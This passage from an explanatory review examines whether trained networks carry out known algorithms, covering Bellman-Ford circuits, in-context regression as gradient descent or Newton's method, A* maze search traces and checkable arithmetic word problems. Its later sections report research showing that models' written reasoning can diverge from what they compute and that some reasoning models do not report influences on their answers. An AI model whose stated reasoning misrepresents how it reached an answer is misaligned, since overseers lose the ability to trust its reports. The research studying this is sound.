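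For example, suppose the gender number is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", the verb number is −1 for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" when the verb number is positive. The map picks out the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. If an experimenter takes the component in that direction from a sentence about a woman and uses it to replace the same component in a sentence about a man, both numbers rise by 3. The verb number goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". The intervention works only because the map transfers a difference in gender to the verb, a connection the model doesn't make in normal operation.

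The researchers call this a *parasite feature*. They found such features in theory and in pretrained language models, using linear maps on grammar and two-digit addition tasks. They concluded that a faithful feature must pass the intervention test, but that a feature can pass without being faithful. Another difficulty remains even without false features. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that more than one algorithm can align with the same network.

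### Interventions without a trained map

The other reply is to intervene on the network's own parts, so that the investigator doesn't have to study the computation through a trained map. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) did this in *MINAR* for a graph network trained on Bellman-Ford. They looked for the network's *circuit*, the small set of connections that produces the answer.

To save time, the researchers estimated how much removing each connection would change the output, instead of removing each one in turn and measuring the change. They ran the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy, in which every link had length zero and the starting values were reversed. For each connection, they multiplied the change in its signal between the two runs by how sensitive the output was to that signal. They then built the circuit from complete paths between input and output that included the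 highest-scoring connections.

The network had 18,240 connections. Most of the scoring methods recovered the same ten-parameter circuit, which earlier theoretical work had predicted to be the smallest that could run the algorithm. Recovering this circuit is much stronger evidence than decoding a distance, because it identifies the parts of the network that add each link length and choose the minimum.

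However, the conditions were unusually favourable. Each of the network's two layers already took a minimum over neighbours, as Bellman-Ford does, so the network only had to learn the addition inside that minimum. Training also penalised large weights, which pushed unnecessary connections towards zero. The two layers could carry out only two steps of the algorithm.

He and colleagues then trained a network on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together. The circuit showed that the network used the distances it had calculated for Bellman-Ford to determine which points were reachable, instead of running a separate breadth-first search. This is easy here because every point except the start begins with a distance of 1,000 and keeps a very large value until a path reaches it. Even a correct record of the points reached at each step would not have revealed that the network was using distances.

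## In-context regression: gradient descent or Newton's method

The graph networks were trained to imitate a known algorithm, so researchers knew which one to check them against. Transformers trained on linear regression receive only examples and correct answers, and several textbook methods would give those answers. Researchers have therefore compared these transformers with more than one scripted algorithm, and they disagree about which one the transformers resemble.

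In each prompt, the transformer receives pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x, and must predict its y. Every y in the prompt comes from the same linear rule y = w·x, but the hidden weights w are different in every prompt. The network's own weights stay fixed, so it has to infer the rule, or do something equivalent, in one pass through its layers. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the version in which x and w each consist of 20 random numbers. The best possible method is least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

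Some methods reach the least-squares answer through a series of increasingly accurate estimates. If a transformer works this way, its layer-by-layer predictions can serve as the execution trace.

### One attention layer as one descent step

Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy)

Here X is the table of example inputs, with one example per row, S is XᵀX, and η is the step size. The first step gives w = ηXᵀy, so the prediction for a new x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). An attention layer can compute this sum by weighting each yᵢ by xᵢ·x and adding the results.

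In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) wrote out weights that make a layer perform one step of gradient descent. The layer also subtracts from each yᵢ the part that the new w already explains, so the next layer works on the remainder, which amounts to a second descent step. The construction uses *linear attention*, which omits the softmax, the operation that turns a standard transformer's attention weightings into positive shares that add up to 1. At about the same time, Akyürek and colleagues published a different construction that needs several layers for each step.

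A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer and compared it with their construction on 10,000 new tasks. The two made nearly identical predictions, which changed in nearly the same way when x changed. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights did just as well.

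The researchers also tested the trained layer on inputs and hidden weights larger than those in training. Its error grew just as the error of one descent step does when η is suited to the training range. This is better evidence than the accurate predictions, because a layer that computed the least-squares answer another way would not be expected to fail in the same way.

The one-layer result is not very surprising. Other researchers have proved that one gradient descent step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on this task, so successful training should lead there. But networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps, and von Oswald and colleagues needed a modified method, GD++, to match them.

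### Both rules on the same two examples

The rival candidate is the iterative form of Newton's method. It keeps an estimate M of the inverse of S and improves it by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy.

Once M equals the inverse of S, w is the least-squares answer.

Suppose that x is a single number and the prompt contains the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the correct w is 3. Then S = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 1×3 + 2×6 = 15. With η = 0.1, gradient descent moves from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25 and 2.625, and halves the error each time. Newton's method, started from M = 0.1, runs as follows:

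| Newton iterations | M | w | Error in w | Descent steps to reach the same w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 2.8125 | 0.1875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.19922 | 2.98828 | 0.01172 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.2000 | 2.99995 | 0.00005 | 16 |

The Newton errors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536 of the original error of 3. Each iteration squares the fraction, so the total number of gradient descent steps needed to match Newton's method doubles with each further iteration.

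With this starting point, gradient descent produces every estimate that Newton's method does, and the two differ only in pace. An investigator who saw a network pass through 2.25 and 2.8125 could not tell from either value alone which method it was using.

The difference grows when the examples cover some directions much more thinly than others. The *condition number* κ measures this unevenness. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, where the eigenvalues are the factors by which S stretches different directions. If S stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, gradient descent diverges in the first direction unless η is below 0.02. At η = 0.01, the error in the second direction shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes 69 steps to halve. Newton's method, started from M = 0.01 in both directions, reduces that error to 28 per cent after seven iterations and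 0.003 per cent after ten. In general, the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows like κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent and like log κ + log log(1/ε) for Newton's method.

### Matching layers to iterations

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in pace to compare the two accounts in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a 12-layer transformer with standard softmax attention on prompts of up to 40 examples. To obtain a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and retrained only its final linear readout, once per layer. (Using a linear readout limits the decoder problem that arose with the graph networks.)

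They measured similarity in two ways. The first was the cosine similarity between the network's errors and a scripted algorithm's errors on the same prompts, which is 1 when the errors are in exact proportion. For the second, they gave the network many new inputs after the same examples, fitted a weight vector to its outputs, and compared that vector with the algorithm's w. They then looked for the number of algorithm steps that best matched each layer.

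By the first measure, each layer added about three iterations of Newton's method. Layer 3 was closest to 2 iterations, layer 4 to 5, layer 5 to 8, layer 7 to 14 and layer 9 to 20. For gradient descent, the researchers tried one step and then multiples of 50. Layer 5 was closest to 50 steps, while layer 9 matched any count from about 700 to 1,300 almost equally well. The step counts for later layers are therefore imprecise, but some single layers clearly made as much progress as hundreds of descent steps.

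Another experiment used data with a condition number of 100. The transformer still matched Newton's method at about 21 iterations, as it had on evenly spread data, but gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

They also gave the task to an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and its errors looked more like those of online gradient descent, which updates w from one example at a time. This control shows that the procedure doesn't make every network look like Newton's method.

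### Similar predictions from different methods

At their best match, the transformer's errors had an average similarity of 0.991 with those of Newton's method and 0.957 with those of gradient descent. These scores alone do little to distinguish the two methods, because both methods and the network end at the least-squares answer. The evidence for Newton's method comes from the middle layers and from how quickly the matching step count rises.

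Even the rate of convergence does not identify one algorithm. BFGS, which approximates the inverse from successive gradients, also matched the transformer at a steady rate from layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues therefore claimed only that the network approximates some *second-order* method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Conjugate gradient, which uses less of that information, converged more slowly than the network.

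They also proved that a transformer can carry out k iterations of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. The trained network can't be using that construction, because its 12 layers would allow only four iterations, not the 20 or so that its predictions matched. The proof also uses a different form of attention from the trained network's. It shows that Newton's method isn't too complicated for a transformer of reasonable depth, but it doesn't show what this transformer computes.

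An intervention could test more than whether the predictions match. In the example above, suppose an experimenter changes w from 2.25 to 1 during the run. Gradient descent continues from the altered value and next reaches 2. Newton's method recalculates w from M, so the change has no effect and w next reaches 2.8125. To try this on a transformer, the experimenter would first have to find where the network stores its estimate, if it stores one at all.

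### The reply from the gradient-descent side

Unlike ordinary gradient descent, GD++ also changes the example inputs at every layer, by x ← (I − γXᵀX)x, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are most spread out. If the spreads in two directions are 1 and 0.5 and γ is 0.5, they become 0.5 and 0.4375 after one layer. The spreads are now almost equal, so a single step size suits both directions.

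Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), including von Oswald, proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ with suitable settings converges at the same rate as Newton's method, and offered this as an explanation of what Fu and colleagues had observed. They describe the network as performing preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the problem before each step. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues cited the same theorem as support for their own claim, since GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse.

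Both sides agree that deep networks converge much faster than ordinary gradient descent. Their remaining dispute is largely about what to call the method, but the two methods also take different steps, which a convergence rate can't distinguish. Newton's method keeps an explicit estimate of the inverse, while GD++ keeps rescaled examples and the residual errors.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) examined the weights instead, in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a table of numbers, a task that includes regression as a special case. They removed unnecessary attention heads and rounded the weights, checking that performance held up. One head per layer was enough, and each head's weights reduced to three numbers. The resulting update rule was GD++ again. When they ran it alongside the network,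 the average squared difference in activations stayed below 0.0006 at every layer.

This is much closer to a trace match than similar predictions alone would be, because the rule came from the trained weights and reproduced the network's internal states. Lutz and colleagues described the rescaling as reminiscent of Newton's method and the prediction updates as reminiscent of gradient descent, which seems fair, since the rule has both parts.

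Linear attention itself accounts for some of the resemblance to regression algorithms. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that at every layer of any linear transformer, however it was trained, the prediction for a new input x is some weight vector multiplied by x. The existence of such a vector is therefore not evidence of a learned algorithm, but the way it changes from layer to layer is. When they varied the noise level between prompts, training produced a method with momentum and noise-dependent rescaling that outperformed GD++. The scripted algorithm that fits best can thus depend on the training data.

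### Standard attention outside the training range

The evidence from weights comes from linear attention, whereas Fu and colleagues studied a standard transformer's predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match to their construction with softmax attention, and only after small changes to the design. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a newer construction for softmax attention on a classification task, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives one for linear attention that calculates the least-squares answer by formula. With so many methods available, the existence of a construction is little evidence of which one a transformer learns in training.

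Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) argued in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* that standard transformers run no regression algorithm. They trained more than 30 small models on rules of the form y = ax + b, then tested them on rules with larger values of a and b. The table compares the average squared error of a 12-layer model with that of two simple methods. Training used a spread of 1.

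| Spread of a and b | Transformer | Average of the three nearest examples | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.3 |

Least squares would make no error in any row. Gradient descent and Newton's method would make some error if stopped before converging, but multiplying every y by ten also multiplies their predictions by ten. Their squared error should therefore rise about a hundredfold from the first row to the last, as it roughly does for the two simple methods. The transformer's squared error rose more than a thousandfold, so it was not executing either rule outside its training range. It was not executing GD++ there either, since GD++ scales in the same way.

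Naim and colleagues traced the failure to *boundary values*, limits on the models' predictions near the largest and smallest values seen in training. They concluded that the models had not used linear regression even on familiar inputs. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a network could approximate a regression algorithm on ordinary values and still be unable to produce a large output, and Fu and colleagues measured their match only on the kind of data used in training. But the result does rule out the stronger claim that these transformers learned an algorithm that works for any linear rule.

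### Language models trained on ordinary text

The transformers in these experiments were trained only on regression prompts. Language models are trained on ordinary text but can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, and von Oswald and colleagues suggested that they might do so by a similar mechanism. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited the mechanistic claim to attention-only transformers on the simple problems studied.

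*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested the broader idea on LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight language model. It compared putting labelled examples in the model's prompt with *fine-tuning* the model on the same examples, which means changing its weights by gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently. The order of the examples in the prompt also affected the answers, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch is unaffected by order because it adds up the contributions of all the examples.

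*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent is also sensitive to order when it processes examples one at a time. That removes the contradiction, but anyone defending the gradient descent account would still need to show that the order effects match. The comparison with fine-tuning also tests a different claim from the one about regression, in which gradient descent updates a small implicit model and the transformer's own weights never change.

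Shen and colleagues also raise a weaker objection. They calculated that the constructed key and query matrices, which produce the attention weightings, would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros at LLaMA's size, and found far fewer near-zero weights in the real model. But the construction fixes only the product of those two matrices. Rotating both in the same way leaves the product unchanged and fills in the zeros, so counting zeros in each matrix separately can't show whether the model implements the construction.

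An experiment with random labels is harder to reconcile with either algorithm. *Learning without training* (2025) describes a 2022 finding that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduces a language model's performance. Neither gradient descent nor Newton's method could do regression from such a prompt, because the only information about w is in the values of y. The model may instead be using the examples mainly to recognise a task it already knows. The paper still treats implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis.

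## Transformers trained on A* search traces in mazes

The regression transformers output only their answers, so researchers had to infer the intermediate steps from numbers inside the models. A transformer can also learn to write out its steps as text before it answers. If the text follows the format of a scripted algorithm, an ordinary program can check every step without a decoder. Researchers have tried this with mazes and A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method from 1968 for finding shortest paths.

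### How A* searches a grid

A* keeps two lists of squares. The *open list* holds squares that it has found but not yet explored from, and the *closed list* holds squares that it has finished with. It ranks each square n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start by the best route found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the number of moves from there to the goal. In a maze, h is usually the Manhattan distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and ignores the walls. At each step, A* moves the open square with the lowest f to the closed list and adds that square's new neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal. Because the Manhattan distance never overestimates the moves still needed, the path it finds is always a shortest one.

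To turn a run into text, researchers log "create x y cG cH" whenever A* puts a square on the open list, and "close x y cG cH" whenever it moves one to the closed list. Here x and y are the square's coordinates, G and H are the values of g and h, and the letter c marks a number as a cost. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, with the start at (0,2) and the goal at (1,0):

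| Step | Trace | f | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | create 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | opens the start |
| 2 | close 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | explores from the start |
| 3 | create 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | opens the start's only free neighbour |
| 4 | close 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | explores from there |
| 5 | create 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | opens one neighbour |
| 6 | create 1 1 c2 c1 | 3 | opens another |
| 7 | close 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | explores from the first of these |
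| 8 | create 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | opens the goal |
| 9 | close 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | closes the goal and stops |

The plan follows the trace: (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0). After step 6, both open squares have an f of 3, so A* could have closed (1,1) first and reached the goal through it in the same number of moves. This would have produced a valid trace that differs from this one.

### Searchformer and Stream of Search

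Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained transformers from scratch on mazes followed by their A* traces and shortest paths. In one experiment, the A* program broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had a single reference trace. They counted an output as correct only if every *token*, or unit of text, matched the reference. The transformers passed this test on more than 90 per cent of new mazes, with outputs that ran to thousands of tokens.

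In later experiments the researchers broke ties at random, which gave each maze many valid traces, and they no longer checked the traces. They counted a maze as solved if any of 64 attempts ended in a shortest path. They also trained a model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. They had it attempt each training puzzle 32 times and retrained it on the shortest output that ended in an optimal plan, if that output was shorter than the original example. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7 per cent of new puzzles optimally, and its traces averaged 26.8 per cent shorter than those of A*. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that it had found a way to plan in fewer search steps.

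Shorter traces are weaker evidence here than for the sorting policies, whose instructions carried out the sorting. A search trace is only text, and Searchformer may have learned to leave out steps that the search needs. It may also have learned to break ties well, since random tie-breaking makes some runs of A* shorter than others and the researchers kept the shortest. Checking whether the shortened traces were still valid would help distinguish these two possibilities.

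In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by computing 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The researchers wrote out 500,000 searches, including dead ends, from 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search. Only 57 per cent of these searches succeeded, but a transformer trained on them solved 51.3 per cent of new problems, compared with 25.7 per cent for one trained only on perfect solutions.

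The transformer's search traces overlapped most with those of one variant of depth-first search, with an average score of 0.57, where 1 would mean that both visited exactly the same states. It therefore seems to have mixed the search methods it was trained on. Its traces contained about 2.2 arithmetic errors each, which reinforcement learning reduced to 0.7.

### Replaying every operation

Neither project had checked whether a maze trace that differed from the reference still obeyed the rules of A*. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, wrote a validator to do this. It reads a trace one operation at a time and carries out each operation on its own open and closed lists. It accepts the trace if it can continue until the goal is closed and the plan agrees with the result. There are seven ways to fail:

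- The text of a step is malformed.
- A step refers to a wall.
- A step creates a square that is not next to the last closed one.
- A step closes a square that is already closed.
- A step closes a square that is not on the open list.
- The trace ends without closing the goal.
- The plan differs from the path that the trace leads to.

The researchers trained two transformers from scratch, each with about 380 million weights, on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 squares per model. One learned from loop-free mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, and the other from mazes with randomly placed walls, like those used for Searchformer. They tested both models on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types. They counted a plan as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it was not the shortest.

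| Test mazes | Wilson-trained: correct plans | Valid traces among these | Random-wall-trained: correct plans | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (no loops) | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal (no loops, many short dead ends) | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
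| Random walls | 0.0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

The Wilson-trained model solved no maze of either type that can contain loops. A* works on any grid, so the model had not learned A* in general. But on new Wilson mazes, it produced a correct plan with a valid trace about 781 times in 1,000. It could not have done this by repeating stored traces, because there are far too many Wilson mazes for 500,000 examples to cover. It had learned to write out a search that works on a certain kind of maze.

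It is less certain whether that search is A*. The seven errors don't include closing a square that doesn't have the lowest f, or writing down the wrong costs, so a model that explored squares in another order, as breadth-first search does, could pass.

### One bad step in a thousand

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether validity holds up on harder mazes. They trained a separate model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, and tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces.

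| Length of the A* trace (tokens) | Correct plans | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

They concluded that the model had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. The drop in accuracy supports this conclusion, since A* does not become less reliable on longer searches.

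The drop in validity is harder to interpret, because the validator rejects a whole trace for one bad step. Each operation takes five tokens, so the longest traces contain about 850. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.92 per cent of its operations right will produce a valid trace of that length only about half the time. Within the training range, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 99.97 per cent per operation. If the model had kept that up, about 78 per cent of the longest traces would have been valid. It must therefore have made errors more often on long mazes, but compounding explains part of the drop. (These are rough estimates, since they cover only runs that ended in a correct plan. In the last row there were just 81 of those, of which 42 had a valid trace.)

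Some errors also don't affect the plan. Suppose the trace on the 3 × 3 grid had an extra line closing a square that the model had never opened. The validator would reject the trace, even though it would still contain every step that leads to the goal. A correct plan after such a trace would therefore not show that the model had found the path by other means.

Mismatches between trace and plan are more informative. In 8.2 per cent of the Wilson-trained model's outputs over all five maze types, the trace obeyed the rules but the plan differed from the path found in the trace. The model may have miscopied a long path or worked out the plan some other way.

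### Traces from other mazes

If a model uses its trace to find the path, training it on irrelevant traces should make it worse at finding paths. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its own correct plan but got another maze's A* trace. Models trained on these *swapped traces* produced no valid trace in any test. Their traces typically began by closing a square that was not the start.

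Their plans were about as good as before, or better. The accuracy of the three Wilson-trained models was as follows:

| Test mazes | No traces | Own traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The difference was larger for the models trained on random walls. Swapped traces raised accuracy from 62.1 to 95.4 per cent on drunkard's-walk caves, which neither model had trained on, and from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent on mazes of the type used in training. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point, accuracy on the caves rose from 66.3 to 87.8 per cent.

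They also trained models on mixtures of swapped and unswapped traces. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy dipped when only some traces were swapped and recovered when all were. They suggest that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness.

The experiment shows that a model can benefit from training on traces without producing valid ones. But because the experiment changed the training data rather than a step within a run, it does not show that the model trained on correct traces ignores the traces it produces. One of the two models may solve mazes by following its trace, and the other by working out the path internally.

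A transformer could plausibly solve a maze internally. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that a linear decoder could reconstruct an entire maze from a small transformer's activations at a single token. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that some models failed when the text described a maze with more connections than they had trained on, but coped when the researchers directly switched on the internal features for the extra connections.

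### Why irrelevant traces might help

One possible explanation for the gain from 10.0 to 83.3 per cent is that each extra token gives the transformer more computation before it outputs a plan. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, makes some large language models more accurate, up to a certain length of filler. However, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) presents evidence that the content of a language model's reasoning matters, not its length.

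Each swapped trace is also still a correct search of some maze, in which new squares are always next to old ones and costs rise by one per move. A model that learns to predict such traces has to learn how the squares of a grid connect, which could help it plan. Training another model on random operations, or on filler of the same length, would show how much of the benefit comes from learning this structure.

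The result may also depend on training from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English:

| Test mazes | No traces | Own traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
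| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than Qwen3-8B did before fine-tuning, when it solved 1.3 per cent of Wilson mazes. But the model trained without traces improved just as much, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing. Correct traces added about 21 points on depth-first mazes, and every correct plan on the three loop-free types came with a valid trace. The researchers caution that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems. In arithmetic word problems, too, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that models trained on swapped traces fall well behind as the number of operations grows.

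### Rewarding only the plan

Many language models that write long chains of thought are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers regardless of the text that precedes them. Valmeekam and colleagues applied a common version, GRPO, to their maze models. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

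All the models became more accurate on the type of maze they had trained on. The model trained on swapped Wilson traces improved from 83.3 to 99.5 per cent accuracy on Wilson mazes but still produced no valid traces. The model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes improved from 40.8 to 63.7 per cent accuracy on Wilson mazes, while the share of its correct plans that had valid traces fell from 89.0 to 52.1 per cent.

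Most of that fall came from an increase in correct plans with invalid traces, which rose from about 45 to 305 out of 1,000 mazes. Correct plans with valid traces fell only from about 363 to 332. So the model mainly learned to solve additional mazes after writing traces that broke the rules. Across all five maze types, the share of outputs whose first error was closing a square that was not on the open list rose from 18.0 to 40.2 per cent.

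Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. The model trained on correct Wilson traces became more accurate on Wilson mazes, and its trace validity on them rose slightly, from 97.1 to 98.2 per cent. In Stream of Search, reinforcement learning made the arithmetic more accurate. The results may differ because a Countdown problem counted as solved only if the search text contained a correct series of sums, whereas the maze models wrote their plan separately, after the trace.

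### Long traces on empty grids

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption among researchers and companies that a longer chain of thought means a model is working harder. They gave 100 grids with no walls to a model trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm. The model solved five, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

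Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of the model's traces with the length of A*'s on ordinary mazes. The match depended on the type of maze. On Wilson mazes, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the mazes with the longest A* traces nearly always had the longest model traces. The linear correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few of the model's traces ran on far too long. On random-wall mazes, both correlations were 0.02.

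Palod and colleagues attribute the match on Wilson mazes to approximate recall of the training data rather than computation adapted to the problem. But the model produced valid searches of mazes it had never seen, so "a procedure that works only on familiar kinds of maze" seems a better description than "recall". An empty grid is simple for a person but very unlike a Wilson maze, where only one route joins any two squares. Trace length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the kind of maze is unfamiliar to the model. The length of a valid trace does reflect the search, because the trace is a record of that search.

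*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) provides similar evidence from language models. It compares the number of tokens they write with the effort people need for the same problems. Sums that require carrying a digit take more tokens for models and more effort for people, and both increases shrink in similar ways when the format of the problem changes. The paper argues that text written purely for show would be unlikely to track such fine details, though it does not take this as proof that the text is faithful.

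### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the maze results as central evidence in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper from the same research group. They argue that the text a model writes before its answer need not correspond to anything the model computes. If the text makes sense to a reader, that may be because the training data contained human reasoning. They claim that users can't rely on such text being interpretable, though not that it never can be.

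Kambhampati and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants rated the long traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the least interpretable of those they saw, although training on these traces produced the most accurate models. In another experiment, people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking the answer itself, with independent software where possible. They speculate that the intermediate text works as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the text means anything to a reader.

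They make an exception for tool calls, which are instructions a model sends to outside software. These calls have a definite meaning because the software acts on them.

The warning about misplaced trust is well supported and does not depend on the maze experiments, which support a narrower claim about computation. These experiments measure whether traces are valid, but *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can be a sound argument even if the model did not rely on it. A model can also rely on a trace that contains mistakes.

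### Text as the state of a computation

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that a chain of thought is not an explanation, but they give it a larger role. They compare a language model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Only the words on the board carry the work forward, even if they are abbreviations nobody else could follow.

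Their formal version is S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is all the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the model's next token to the text. Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To reach 42, the program first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs all of these numbers, but they don't reveal the formula. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. Its trace would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which looks wrong, but the program would work just as well.

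A validator would reject that second trace, so an invalid A* trace could still carry useful information that the validator can't recognise. This seems unlikely for the swapped models, which learned from traces assigned at random, but an experimenter could test it. After a swapped model has written its trace, the experimenter would replace it with one of the same length from another run and let the model write its plan. If the plan stayed the same, the original trace did not carry information about the maze.

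The same test would be more useful on a model trained on correct traces. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a strong case for reasoning in the visible text would need experiments like this, which change the text while holding the amount of computation fixed. On the 3 × 3 grid, an experimenter could replace steps 7 to 9 with a search that reaches the goal through (1,1). A model that takes its plan from the trace should go through (1,1), while one that finds the path internally might still go through (0,0).

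*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests a cruder change to the reasoning text of large reasoning models. It inserts a hint into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models and counts how often an expected item then disappears from their answers. The paper concludes that the reasoning text influences the answers and that the models do not report this influence.

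## Grade-school arithmetic with solutions a program can check

A program could replay the maze traces because they followed a fixed format. Language models usually explain their arithmetic in ordinary prose, which no program can check reliably. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by using iGSM, which generates word problems modelled on GSM8K, a widely used set of about 8,500 grade-school problems. iGSM keeps the whole calculation behind each problem, so software can check every step of a solution.

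### One problem and its solution

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues re-examine the benchmark in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* and give a short example. In plainer English than the generator's, it states four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is part of the intestine.)
- Each estuary has two walruses.
- Each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

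The question is how many organs there are in each salt marsh. The reference solution has five steps:

| Step | Quantity | Depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ilea per manatee | nothing | 18 |
| 2 | manatees per marsh | step 1 | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| 3 | salivary glands per manatee | step 2 | 21 |
| 4 | organs per manatee | steps 1 and 3 | 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16 |
| 5 | organs per marsh | steps 2 and 4 | 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14 |

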